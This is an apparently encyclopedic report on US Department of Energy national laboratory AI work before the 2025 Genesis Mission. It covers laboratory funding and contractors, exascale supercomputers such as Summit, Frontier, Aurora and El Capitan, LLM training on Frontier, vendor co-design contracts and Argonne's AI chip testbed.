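# Energy Department national laboratory AI programs before the Genesis Mission

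## The Energy Department's laboratories and the Genesis Mission in brief

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, a network that grew out of the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Their staff design and maintain nuclear weapons, run particle accelerators and X-ray sources, study materials, climate and genomes, and operate some of the fastest computers in the world. From about 2015 they also began using artificial intelligence (AI) in their research. They built supercomputers that could train neural networks as well as run simulations, tested new AI chips, trained their own models and examined models from private companies. In November 2025 President Trump put the department in charge of the Genesis Mission, a national program of AI for science that runs on the same laboratories and many of the same machines.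 How much the earlier work shaped the mission depends in part on what the laboratories are and how they are funded.

### Why an energy department runs supercomputers

The department keeps the nuclear stockpile for historical reasons. After World War II, Congress debated whether civilians or the military should control atomic power. It chose civilians and in 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission to take over the wartime weapons complex. The oil embargoes of the 1970s persuaded Congress to reorganize. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024), Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and three years later merged the weapons and research work with several energy agencies. The new department opened on October 1, 1977.

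Weapons designers had always needed heavy calculation, but for decades they could check their results by exploding a device. According to Sandia Lab News, the United States stopped all nuclear explosive testing after a test code-named Divider in September 1992, and the department turned to computer simulation. In 1995 President Clinton announced that the country would keep its arsenal without tests. The department responded with a program called stockpile stewardship and, alongside it, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), which paid for computers far larger than the market then offered. Russell (2015), in *‘ASCI’ Turns 20; David Turek Offers IBM Retrospective*, credits the two with driving much of American supercomputing for some time afterwards. An early ASCI machine, built by Intel for Sandia National Laboratories, passed a trillion operations a second using 7,264 ordinary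 Pentium Pro processors, with a quarter of its hardware not yet installed. The laboratory's director called it a step toward a "computational-centered program" in Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time*.

Weapons work explains the urgency and much of the money, but the tradition of letting outside scientists use some of the machines comes from the civilian laboratories. Argonne, near Chicago, built its own digital computer in the 1950s for nuclear physics and reactor engineering, according to the laboratory's *History of AI Innovation at Argonne*. In 2004 Congress authorized "leadership" computers for open research, and the department placed them at Argonne and at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Civilian physicists and weapons designers solve similar equations and buy from the same few vendors, so each side benefited from technology the other paid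 to develop. By November 2024 DOE laboratories held the top three places on the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. A weapons machine at Lawrence Livermore in California ranked first, followed by open-science machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne. The ranking covers only computers whose owners submit results, and companies that train large AI models mostly do not.

### The laboratories and their contractors

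The Office of Science is one of the two parts of the department that matter most for AI. It funds most of DOE's basic research and oversees 10 of the 17 laboratories, including Argonne and Oak Ridge. Its appropriation for fiscal year 2024 was $8.24 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). The office's Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) program funds the open-science supercomputers, which researchers from universities and companies can apply to use.

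The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which Congress made a semi-autonomous agency inside the department in 2000, is responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. It oversees only three laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia), but these account for about half of the laboratory system's costs, and their largest computers do mainly classified work. The remaining four laboratories answer to offices for energy technology and environmental cleanup. Any AI program for the whole department therefore has to work under two chains of command and two very different sets of security rules.

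Federal employees run only one of the 17 laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Contractors run the rest. A company set up by the University of Chicago runs Argonne, and a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research nonprofit Battelle runs Oak Ridge. The government owns the sites and sets the mission, while the contractor hires the scientists and manages the work. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, traces the arrangement to World War II, when officials doubted that the civil service could recruit and keep scientific talent. Many federal limits on pay and hiring still do not apply to contractors.

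The contracts run for up to five years at a time but can be renewed for decades. Battelle has operated Pacific Northwest National Laboratory under the same contract since 1964. The Office of Science grades the contractors at its own ten laboratories every year. According to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories*, the grade determines a contractor's fee and its chance of a contract extension. In 2009 the department estimated that a competition to replace a contractor took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million, and it conceded that new contractors had mostly done no better than the old ones.

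Critics disagree about whether the department supervises its contractors too little or too much. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has listed DOE's contract management as a high risk for waste and mismanagement since the early 1990s. In 2013, three think tanks from across the political spectrum complained that layers of federal approval had taken away the flexibility that justified using contractors. The two complaints conflict less than they seem to, because in 2009 the auditors narrowed their warning to major contracts and projects in NNSA and the cleanup program. That leaves out the Office of Science laboratories where most of the open AI work took place.

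Gallo explains that federal regulations reserve centers of this kind for research that neither the government nor private firms could do as effectively, and forbid them to use their privileged access to compete with companies for federal research contracts. Simulating a warhead or a fusion plasma easily meets the first requirement, but training a general-purpose language model is harder to justify when companies are spending billions on the same thing.

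### Three ways to pay for AI research

Program budgets paid for the largest items. Each year Congress appropriates money to an office like ASCR, whose managers assign it to laboratories for stated purposes such as operating a supercomputer, maintaining a software library, or developing a processor with a vendor. A machine that costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes years to plan would be hard to fund any other way. The drawback is that officials start work on a budget request well over a year before a laboratory can spend the money, which is a long time in AI.

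Competitive grants spread smaller sums more widely. The department announces a topic and an amount, teams from laboratories, universities and companies submit proposals, and program managers choose among them with advice from expert reviewers. DOE kept this method for the Genesis Mission. A call in March 2026 offered $293 million for work on 21 research challenges and drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, according to the department's *FACT SHEET* (2026). Such competition brings in ideas from outside the laboratories, but applicants put a great deal of work into proposals that are not funded.

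The third source, laboratory-directed research and development (LDRD), lets a laboratory pursue its own ideas without a request from a program office. The laboratory adds a small percentage to the cost of its work for DOE and other sponsors and pools the money. At Argonne's 2025 rate of 2.84 percent, a $1 million project added $28,400 to the pool. Staff compete for the money through internal management and peer review, and DOE must agree to each project before work begins. The practice is as old as the Atomic Energy Commission. DOE made it a formal program in 1985 and gave it its present name in 1991. Congress caps the charge at 6 percent for most laboratories and requires the three weapons laboratories to charge between 5 and 7 percent.

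The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) shows that the laboratories spent $1.01 billion this way in fiscal year 2025, on 2,648 projects in all fields of science. The table below covers six laboratories that have large computing centers, using the report's figures and Gallo's list of contractors.

| Laboratory | Overseer | Contractor | Total costs, FY2025 ($ million) | LDRD ($ million) | LDRD rate |
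|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne | Office of Science | UChicago Argonne | 1,206 | 34 | 2.84% |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Office of Science | University of California | 1,208 | 29 | 2.43% |
| Oak Ridge | Office of Science | UT-Battelle | 2,127 | 65 | 3.07% |
| Lawrence Livermore | NNSA | Lawrence Livermore National Security | 2,986 | 177 | 5.92% |
| Los Alamos | NNSA | Triad National Security | 4,101 | 227 | 5.54% |
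| Sandia | NNSA | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | 4,843 | 265 | 5.48% |

The weapons laboratories accounted for two thirds of all spending on Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD). The average project across the system cost about $380,000, enough for a few people to try out a method for a year but far too little for a large computer. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD)* describes the program as a proving ground for concepts that DOE's regular programs often take up later. A laboratory could therefore start AI work early on its own authority, but needed support from Congress to expand it.

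### Training compute and numerical precision

Comparing the laboratories' computers with the companies' models takes a little arithmetic. A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which training changes step by step until the output fits the data. The data for a language model come as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the total number of operations in a training run is roughly

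C = 6 × parameters × tokens

and C is the model's training compute. The 6 has a simple origin. For each token, the network multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Training then works backward through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and this takes about four more. Some models use only part of their parameters on any given token, in which case only the active ones count. The formula also leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which becomes significant in very long texts.

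Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10), or 1.2 × 10^20, operations. A chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second would do 5 × 10^13 operations a second at 40 percent utilization, the share of peak speed achieved during training. It would finish in 2.4 million seconds, or about 28 days. A thousand such chips would finish in 40 minutes at the same utilization, but utilization often drops when more chips are used because they have to keep exchanging results.

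A computer's peak speed means little unless the precision of the calculations is also given. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, while a 16-bit number in the common format holds only about three. Simulations of the climate or of a warhead advance in many small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so rounding errors can accumulate, and such codes have traditionally used 64 bits. In training a neural network, a little more rounding error seldom matters because each adjustment is only an estimate from a small sample of the data, although engineers usually keep some sums at 32 bits for safety. Using 16-bit numbers also takes a quarter of the memory that 64-bit numbers need and much smaller circuits, so a chip designer can fit in far more arithmetic units.

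Summit, which Oak Ridge unveiled in 2018, shows how much a supercomputer's peak speed depends on numerical precision. Each of its 27,648 Nvidia V100 processors had a peak of about 7.8 trillion operations a second at 64 bits and 125 trillion at 16 bits, though the higher figure applied only to the matrix multiplications that dominate neural networks. The whole machine could therefore do about 0.2 × 10^18 operations a second at 64 bits and 3.5 × 10^18 at 16 bits. "Exascale" normally means at least 10^18 operations a second at 64 bits, so Summit fell well short. An "AI exaflop" is the same number of operations a second at lower precision, and Summit had more than three of them. Vendors now also quote speeds at 8 and even 4 bits, which are higher still.

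### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the Secretary of Energy to build a single platform that joins the laboratories' supercomputers to federal scientific data. Researchers are to use it to train foundation models for science (large models that they can adapt to many tasks) and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department's stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's Under Secretary for Science, leads the mission, and was still leading it when Zhang (2026) reported an interview with him in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, coordinates the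 other agencies. The order committed no funding, as McKenzie (2025) noted in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, but it set deadlines. The department had 90 days to identify the computing resources it could use and 270 days to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform. It could hardly have met this schedule without machines and staff already in place.

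### Timeline, 2015 to 2025

- July 2015: President Obama creates the National Strategic Computing Initiative and gives DOE the task of reaching exascale.
- 2016: DOE starts the Exascale Computing Project. With the National Cancer Institute, it also begins CANDLE, which applies deep learning to cancer research.
- June 2018: Oak Ridge unveils Summit.
- July to October 2019: The laboratories hold a series of "AI for Science" town halls. In September DOE sets up its Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office to coordinate AI across the department.
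- May 2022: Frontier, at Oak Ridge, becomes the first exascale machine on the TOP500.
- May 2023: The laboratories publish a second, broader agenda, *AI for Science, Energy, and Security*.
- July 2024: DOE proposes Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a large AI program that would need money from Congress.
- November 2024: El Capitan, the weapons machine at Lawrence Livermore, takes first place on the TOP500.
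- January 2025: OpenAI agrees to install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for the use of the three weapons laboratories.
- November 24, 2025: President Trump launches the Genesis Mission.

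## Exascale supercomputers as machines for AI

DOE's main computing effort in the decade before the Genesis Mission was building exascale supercomputers, and AI was a small part of the plan. The machines could still train neural networks because they used graphics processing units (GPUs), the only practical way to reach exascale. GPUs use much less power per calculation than ordinary processors (CPUs), and they do thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits both simulations and neural networks.

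### The Exascale Computing Project

The Exascale Computing Project ran from 2016 to 2024 and cost $1.8 billion. The Office of Science and NNSA sponsored it jointly, mainly to get scientific software ready for the new machines. According to the project's *Overview of the ECP*, it was part of a wider Exascale Computing Initiative, which separately covered the purchase of the machines, the rooms that housed them and the vendors' final engineering work.

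The project had three parts. Application teams rewrote about 25 scientific codes to run on GPUs, including models of wind farms, earthquakes and small nuclear reactors. Software teams developed about 70 shared products, such as mathematical libraries and programming tools. A hardware and integration group paid six vendors for research on exascale components and tested everything on the laboratories' computers.

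The sponsors required at least half of 11 chosen applications to run 50 times better than at the start of the project, and 10 did, according to *Exascale Computing Project* (Kothe, 2025), a retrospective by the scientist who directed the project for most of its life. The software outlasted the project. Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley all installed its main collection of more than 100 packages, which the teams had tested together. More than 1,000 researchers also learned to program GPUs during the project, which was probably its most useful contribution to later AI work.

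Kothe estimates that AI received "arguably" less than 5 percent of the money. The project's leaders took six months to persuade their sponsors to start any formal AI work, then gave eight laboratories $500,000 each and told them to organize themselves and choose a leader. Kothe thought it naive for the project to attempt foundation models, but wanted some of its staff to work on AI full time. He now calls the AI software of those years a missed opportunity and asks whether the project should have sought more time and money to pursue it.

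In a late burst of activity up to March 2024, four teams tried out machine learning on Frontier, according to *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin, 2024), the final report to the department's computing advisers. One team studied materials for the wall of a fusion reactor. It trained neural networks in a single day to imitate quantum calculations of tungsten alloys, a job that had previously taken weeks. It then used networks of this kind in large simulations, which took only four days on Frontier and showed that helium from the reactor would make one candidate material porous.

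### Summit, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan

Summit, which preceded the exascale machines, was the first large DOE computer with circuits made for neural networks. The 64-bit speeds and power figures in the table come from TOP500 test runs. The 16-bit peaks are the vendors' rated speeds per chip multiplied by the number of chips.

| Machine | Date | Processors | 64-bit speed (exaflops) | 16-bit peak (AI exaflops) | GPU memory | Power |
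|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, Oak Ridge | June 2018 | 9,216 IBM CPUs, 27,648 Nvidia V100 GPUs | 0.15 | 3.5 | 16 GB per GPU, 0.4 PB in all | 10 MW |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | May 2022 | 9,408 AMD CPUs, 37,632 AMD MI250X cards | 1.35 | 14.4 | 64 GB per effective GPU, 4.8 PB in all | 25 MW |
| Aurora, Argonne | Installed June 2023, exascale May 2024 | 21,248 Intel CPUs, 63,744 Intel GPUs with two tiles each | 1.01 | Up to 53 | 64 GB per tile, 8.2 PB in all | 39 MW |
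| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore | November 2024 | 44,544 AMD MI300A chips, each a CPU and GPU in one package | 1.81 | 44 | 128 GB per chip, 5.7 PB in all | 30 MW |

Frontier's 16-bit peak follows from its parts. Each of its 9,408 nodes holds four AMD cards, and each card carries two separate dies that software treats as two GPUs. A node therefore has eight effective GPUs, each with a peak of 191.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second (191.5 teraflops):

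9,408 × 8 × 191.5 × 10^12 ≈ 14.4 × 10^18

Frontier's 75,264 effective GPUs provide 14.4 AI exaflops. Aurora has more, with 127,488 GPU tiles, but its AI exaflops figure is an upper bound because the chips slow down under heavy load.

The two machines were much closer in measured speed. One benchmark solves a large set of equations mostly at low precision and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. In May 2024 Aurora reached 10.6 exaflops on it and Frontier 10.2, according to Diachin. These speeds were about 20 percent of Aurora's 16-bit peak and about 70 percent of Frontier's. Based on this result, a brochure by the Exascale Computing Project (2024) called Aurora the world's fastest machine for AI. The benchmark is limited evidence for that claim, because it does not train a neural network and the companies with the largest AI clusters do not submit results for it.

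El Capitan has the highest measured speed of the four, but it contributed little to open AI research because Lawrence Livermore moved it to classified weapons work after a short period of unclassified science.

### Training on a machine built for simulation

Memory is the first obstacle to training a large model. Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, counted at least 14 bytes for every parameter: six for two copies of the parameter at different precisions, four for its latest correction and four for a running average of past corrections. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters needs 14 terabytes. Each effective GPU on Frontier has 64 gigabytes, so the model would fill about 220 of them before any training data was loaded. The true requirement is higher, and the paper elsewhere puts it at 24 terabytes.

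Training a model across hundreds of GPUs depends on the network between them. The laboratories had an advantage because large simulations also exchange data constantly, and DOE had long paid for fast connections among all the nodes of a machine. Connections are still slower between GPUs that are farther apart. On Frontier, the two GPUs on one card share four links that each carry 50 gigabytes a second in each direction. Connections between cards in the same node are about half as fast, and a link between nodes carries only 25 gigabytes a second in each direction. Training runs well only if most of the traffic stays inside a node.

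Simulations regularly save their state to disk, and the laboratories built file systems that can absorb these huge files quickly. This helps AI training runs, which need to save their state too. But training also involves reading many small pieces of data in random order, which such file systems handle less well. Summit had fast flash drives in each node, so users could copy their data close to the GPUs first. For Aurora, Intel developed, partly with DOE research money, a storage system called DAOS that handles small, scattered reads better.

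Scheduling is a bigger difference from commercial practice. An AI company can give a whole cluster to one model for months, whereas Frontier serves many research teams and its standard queue runs no job for longer than 12 hours. A long training run must therefore save its state, stop, and wait in the queue to resume, perhaps dozens of times.

Equipment failures interrupt runs too. Even if each of Frontier's 75,264 effective GPUs failed only once in ten years on average, one would fail about every 70 minutes. In ordinary training all the GPUs work in step, so one failure stops the whole run and loses everything computed since the last save. Simulation codes have the same problem, and laboratory staff had years of practice restarting them. Kothe lists fault tolerance among the things the Exascale Computing Project's software plan left out.

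The laboratories also paid for 64-bit circuits in these chips that do nothing during 16-bit training. Some scientific calculations don't need those circuits either. Before Oak Ridge launched Summit, its staff ran a genetics calculation there at mixed precision and obtained the same results as an older machine at 64 bits, according to Mccorkle (2018), in *ORNL launches Summit Supercomputer*. The calculation ran at 1.88 × 10^18 operations a second, more than nine times Summit's 64-bit peak.

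### Moving Megatron-DeepSpeed to Frontier

Most AI software assumed Nvidia hardware, and none of the three exascale machines has any. Dash and colleagues, most of them at Oak Ridge, set out to run Megatron-DeepSpeed on Frontier. Microsoft had built this program for training large language models on top of Nvidia's Megatron-LM. The team had to make four changes:

1. Parts of the program were in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language, which AMD chips cannot run. The team translated them with a conversion tool into HIP, AMD's close equivalent, compiled the result and connected it to the Python code that controls the training.
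2. DeepSpeed normally compiles some of its routines at the moment a run needs them. This failed with AMD's software, so the team compiled them all in advance and switched the feature off.
3. All the GPUs in a run must first make contact through one coordinating node. The team altered the program to accept that node's address and wrote a script to take it from the list of nodes that Frontier's scheduler assigns.
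4. The program relied on Nvidia's library for mixing 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. The team worked with AMD's developers to obtain an AMD version, and also adapted FlashAttention, a faster way to relate the tokens of a text to one another. FlashAttention alone raised speed by up to 30 percent.

None of these steps is very hard for a specialist, but a researcher with Nvidia chips could skip all of them. AMD's engineers also had to help.

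The team then had to decide how to divide a model among the GPUs. One method splits every layer of the network across several GPUs, which must exchange results after each layer, so the team kept each split within a node's eight GPUs. Another method gives successive groups of layers to different GPUs, like stations on an assembly line. Some stations are idle while the line fills and empties. The idle share is roughly the number of stations divided by the number of pieces of work that pass through. For a trillion-parameter model, the team used 64 stations and 1,600 pieces, which left the GPUs idle about 4 percent of the time. One copy of the model occupied 8 × 64 = 512 GPUs. The team used more GPUs by running several copies on different data and averaging their corrections.

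An automated search tested combinations of settings for a model with 175 billion parameters, using 128 nodes in jobs of up to 20 minutes. Many jobs ran out of memory. The most important setting was the number of text samples a GPU handled at a time.

With the best settings, Frontier's chips reached 38 percent of their peak speed for a model with 22 billion parameters, 36 percent for 175 billion and 32 percent for a trillion. Nvidia's engineers and their partners had reported 52 percent in 2021 for a model of about a trillion parameters on 3,072 Nvidia chips.

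The test was also short, running the trillion-parameter model for ten training steps, enough to measure speed but far too few to produce a usable model. The largest test used 3,072 effective GPUs, about 4 percent of Frontier. Speed per GPU did not fall between 1,024 and 3,072 GPUs, but only because the team gave the machine more text per step. At 3,072 GPUs, each step took in 9,600 samples of 2,048 tokens, or nearly 20 million tokens. The largest step the team knew of in training an open model was 16 million tokens. Scaling up the same way to all of Frontier would use 147 copies of the model and about 480 million tokens a step, and Dash and colleagues warn that training can fail to converge when steps grow too large. Holding the amount of text fixed avoids this problem, but it reduced the trillion-parameter model's efficiency by 13 percent even at 3,072 GPUs. For training a single language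 model, the full machine was therefore less useful than its peak speed suggests.

### Did exascale spending shape AI chips?

The Department of Energy (DOE) has claimed a larger role in AI than its own training runs support. In a 2024 handout for FASST, its proposed AI program, the department credited its exascale investments with critical parts of the GPUs behind commercial AI. DOE's *What is Super Intelligence?*, a later web page that uses the Trump administration's term for AI, repeats the claim but credits "early investments in high-performance computing" instead.

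Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who had left a DOE laboratory for the AI infrastructure industry, took the opposite view in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, a public response to the department's request for comments on FASST. Lockwood's test case is the tensor core, a circuit in Nvidia's GPUs that multiplies small matrices at low precision and performs most of the computation in AI training. Summit was the first flagship supercomputer to have tensor cores. Lockwood argues that Oak Ridge did not mention them when it launched the machine and that they did not feature in the science that followed, and concludes that Summit had "no bearing" on their invention.

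Oak Ridge clearly knew that it had bought a machine suited to AI. The launch release that Mccorkle wrote for the laboratory does not use the words "tensor core," but it gives Summit's speed as 3.3 × 10^18 mixed-precision operations a second, which the machine could not reach without them. In the same release, an Oak Ridge director praises Summit's "AI-optimized hardware." The genetics calculation also used tensor cores, according to WikiChip Fuse's *ORNL’s 200-petaFLOPS Summit Supercomputer Has Arrived, To Become World’s Fastest*.

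Although DOE knew about the circuits, Lockwood is probably right that it did not cause Nvidia to build them. Nvidia describes tensor cores as "designed specifically for deep learning." The company presented the chip in May 2017, a year before Summit's launch. Its head of GPU engineering said then that the aim was a great chip for both AI and supercomputing, BigDATAwire (2017) reported, so laboratories were among the customers Nvidia had in mind. But no public record links the tensor core to a DOE contract. The research that DOE is known to have bought from Nvidia in those years concerned other subjects, such as energy-efficient processors and the links between them.

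DOE has a much better claim to an earlier step. *Government, University, & Industry Cooperation* (Dally 2025), by Nvidia's chief scientist, lists a DOE-funded university project of 2001 on a "streaming supercomputer," which produced the programming language Brook. Ian Buck, who developed Brook, joined Nvidia in 2004 and helped create CUDA, which made GPUs usable for general calculation and later for deep learning. Dally had worked on the project and was arguing for federal research funding, so his account is not neutral, but it gives a specific sequence of people and products. The project began 15 years before the Exascale Computing Project, so it supports the department's newer wording but not the older one.

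AMD offers the best evidence that exascale funding itself advanced AI hardware. DOE began paying the company for exascale research in 2012, when AMD had almost no standing in data centers, according to The Next Platform's *AMD's Long And Winding Road To The Hybrid CPU-GPU Instinct MI300A* (2024). *A Research Retrospective on the AMD Exascale Computing Journey* (Loh, Schulte and colleagues, 2023), a paper by AMD's own engineers, describes how DOE-supported research into a GPU without graphics functions shaped the separate line of chips that AMD now sells for supercomputing and machine learning. Joint studies of failures at the laboratories also led to better error correction in HBM3, a type of memory used in AI chips from several makers.

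The same paper shows the limits of DOE's influence. AMD was already developing stacked memory before the program began, and its engineers say the company switched to chiplets, small dies combined in one package, mainly because of the rising cost of silicon. They also recall that DOE wanted to avoid funding work that would mostly benefit other markets. Any help to commercial AI was therefore a side effect. The Exascale Computing Project's *“Forward” Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence* quotes Nvidia's Matthew Bolitho as saying that the last round of contracts gave the company a "mandate" to start early on technologies it was already considering. That suggests DOE got some work started sooner but did not originate it.

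Exascale spending helped create a competitor to Nvidia in AI chips, but it did not create the Nvidia chips on which companies built the first large language models. DOE's handout gave the spending too much credit.

### The machines against commercial clusters in 2026

The three exascale machines remain among the fastest computers in the world for 64-bit simulation, but companies have built far more powerful machines for training AI models. Nvidia rates its H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Frontier's peak 16-bit speed equals that of about 14,600 H100s, and El Capitan's equals that of about 44,000. Elon Musk's company xAI was running a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips of that generation in 2024, and companies have since built larger clusters with faster chips.

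AI companies also build supercomputers much faster than DOE does. Oak Ridge asked for bids for Frontier in 2018, and the machine appeared on the TOP500 list in 2022. Lockwood notes that xAI and Nvidia took less than three weeks from installing the first rack of an exascale machine to running the first job, though that excludes planning and construction. Lockwood attributes the gap to different priorities: DOE accepts long reviews to get more computing for its money, while AI companies pay extra for speed. DOE has also lost much of its influence as a customer. Four buyers accounted for almost half of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2024, and Lockwood estimates that each bought more than the department's computing programs could afford.

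In October 2025 DOE announced Solstice, a machine for Argonne with 100,000 Nvidia chips. According to *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* (Marshall, 2025), it would be the largest in the laboratory system. It would have as many chips as xAI's cluster had in 2024, though of a newer generation.

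## Testing new AI chips and co-designing hardware with vendors

DOE also tried to influence computer hardware before buying it. Through co-design, it paid chip makers for research years ahead of a purchase, and laboratory scientists worked on the designs with the companies' engineers. Laboratories also set up testbeds, small systems built around unusual chips, so researchers could learn what each chip did well. Co-design money went mostly to established companies and was aimed first at simulation. The testbeds gave startups making chips for neural networks a way to get their hardware into the laboratories.

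### Research contracts with chip makers

The contracts grew out of concerns about memory and power. Processors' arithmetic speed was rising faster than their ability to fetch data from memory, so more and more of their arithmetic units stood idle. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2012) warned DOE's computing advisers that the department might have to buy nine or ten times as much hardware to run its simulations two or three times faster. The laboratory also described a $180 million machine with an electricity bill of $150 million. The Office of Science and NNSA jointly funded five rounds of research on these problems.

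| Round | Year | DOE funding ($ million) | Companies | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastForward 1 | 2012 | 62.5 | AMD, IBM, Intel, Nvidia, Whamcloud | Processors, memory, storage |
| DesignForward 1 | 2013 | 25.4 | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel, Nvidia | Networks between processors |
| FastForward 2 | 2014 | 99.2 | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel, Nvidia | Memory and complete nodes |
| DesignForward 2 | 2015 | 10 | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel | Whole systems |
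| PathForward | 2017 | 258 | AMD, Cray, HPE, IBM, Intel, Nvidia | Turning designs into products |

The five rounds came to about $455 million over eight years, and individual awards were modest. In 2012 Nvidia received $12.4 million, AMD $12.6 million and Intel $19 million. Each company had to pay at least 40 percent of the cost of its research, which brought total PathForward funding to at least $430 million, according to *DOE Shells Out $258 Million to Six Vendors to Develop Exascale Hardware* (Feldman, 2017). In return the companies kept the intellectual property. DOE wanted technology it could later buy as an ordinary product, and a department official told the Exascale Computing Project that DOE looked for things that were "first of a kind but not one of a kind."

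Laboratory experts reviewed the proposals, tracked each contract's milestones and gave the companies "proxy apps," short programs that reproduce the most demanding parts of a large simulation code, such as its pattern of memory use. Engineers could study them to see what scientific simulations required from a chip. At joint workshops, laboratory staff also ran their own calculations on Intel's software simulators of future hardware, early enough for the results to affect the design.

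Several results reached the exascale machines, including El Capitan's combined CPU and GPU package, the Slingshot network that connects the nodes in all three machines, and Aurora's DAOS storage system. The contracts also set a goal of 20 megawatts per exaflop, and Frontier needed less than 19 per exaflop in its TOP500 run. IBM and Nvidia took part in PathForward, but none of the three machines uses their processors. The Exascale Computing Project says the research made some of the bids more competitive, which is plausible but hard to verify from outside.

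### How dataflow and wafer-scale chips differ from GPUs

A GPU usually works through a neural network one operation at a time. It reads the inputs from memory chips beside the processor, does the arithmetic, writes the results back and starts the next operation. Much of the time and energy goes into moving data. For a dataflow chip, such as those made by the California company SambaNova, a compiler lays the network out across the chip. Each group of circuits handles one operation and passes its results straight to the next group, so intermediate results can stay on the chip. The drawback is that the compiler must plan the whole layout before the first calculation.

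Cerebras, another California company, addresses the same problem by making a very large chip. Chip factories print many processors on a round silicon wafer and then cut it up. Cerebras leaves the largest possible square in one piece, 46,225 square millimeters, about the size of a dinner plate. Its second-generation wafer has 850,000 cores. *Breaking the mold* (Perez, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) explains that each core can read its own 48 kilobytes of memory in a single clock cycle and send a message to a neighboring core in one cycle.

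Those small memories total 40 gigabytes, less than the 64 gigabytes of one effective GPU on Frontier. To train a large model, Cerebras therefore keeps the parameters in a separate memory unit and streams them onto the wafer as needed.

### Argonne's AI Testbed

Argonne opened its AI Testbed in 2020 to learn how new AI chips could work alongside its supercomputers. Outside researchers can propose projects. The table shows the testbed's main systems in November 2025, as described in *ALCF AI Testbeds* (Emani and Sastry, 2025), a training talk by two of the laboratory's computer scientists.

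| Chip | Number of chips | Fast memory on each chip | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-3 | 4 wafers | 44 GB | Training, serving models, simulation |
| SambaNova SN30 | 64 | 0.3 GB | Training |
| SambaNova SN40L | 32 | 0.52 GB | Serving models |
| Groq GroqChip | 72 | 0.23 GB | Serving models |
| Graphcore Bow | 64 | 0.9 GB | Irregular workloads |

Inference means running a trained model for users. Groq designed its chip to answer one request at a time with very little delay. The chip relies on its small on-chip memory, so a large model has to be split across many chips. The British company Graphcore built its processor from 1,472 cores that can each run a different program, which helps when a calculation does not divide into identical pieces. Argonne was also preparing 32 chips from Tenstorrent, a newer company, for inference and simulation.

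The talk's main comparison of training speeds uses GenSLM, a language model for genetic sequences instead of text. Argonne tested a 13-billion-parameter version. Eight Nvidia A100 GPUs processed 1,150 tokens a second, and eight SambaNova SN30 chips processed 9,795. A single Cerebras CS-2, the CS-3's predecessor, processed 29,061 while using only 40 percent of its wafer. For the same energy, the SambaNova chips did 5.6 times as much work as the GPUs, and the Cerebras wafer did 6.5 times as much.

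The GPUs in this test were surprisingly slow. By the usual formula for training compute, 1,150 tokens a second comes to

6 × (13 × 10^9) × 1,150 ≈ 9 × 10^13

operations a second. The eight A100s have a combined 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15, so they ran at less than 4 percent of it. Dash and colleagues reached 38 percent on Frontier with a model of 22 billion parameters. At that rate the eight A100s would process about 12,000 tokens a second, more than SambaNova's chips and about 40 percent as many as the wafer. The formula undercounts the work for long genetic sequences, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Long sequences also fill a GPU's memory and may have forced it to work in very small batches. The test suggests that the new chips handle very long sequences well, but it is weak evidence that they beat GPUs at training in general.

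Emani and Sastry also report that moving programs to the new chips took effort, compiling them was slow, some standard AI software did not run, and the debugging tools were poor. Scientists at Argonne's X-ray source used SambaNova's chips to reconstruct three-dimensional images at full resolution from data they would otherwise have had to shrink first. But they found weak support for the Fourier transform, a basic operation in that kind of imaging.

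### Accelerators at Livermore and Sandia

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory connected its AI chips directly to supercomputers. In 2020 it attached a Cerebras system to Lassen, an unclassified machine, and soon afterwards a SambaNova system to a cluster called Corona. The laboratory wanted to speed up "cognitive simulation," in which a neural network takes over part of a physics calculation. The supercomputer runs the physics on its CPUs and GPUs, sends the neural network's share of the work to the AI chip and uses the answer in its next steps. The laboratory's *Innovative HPC Architectures* argues that this lets each part of a job run on the hardware that suits it, instead of leaving expensive processors idle.

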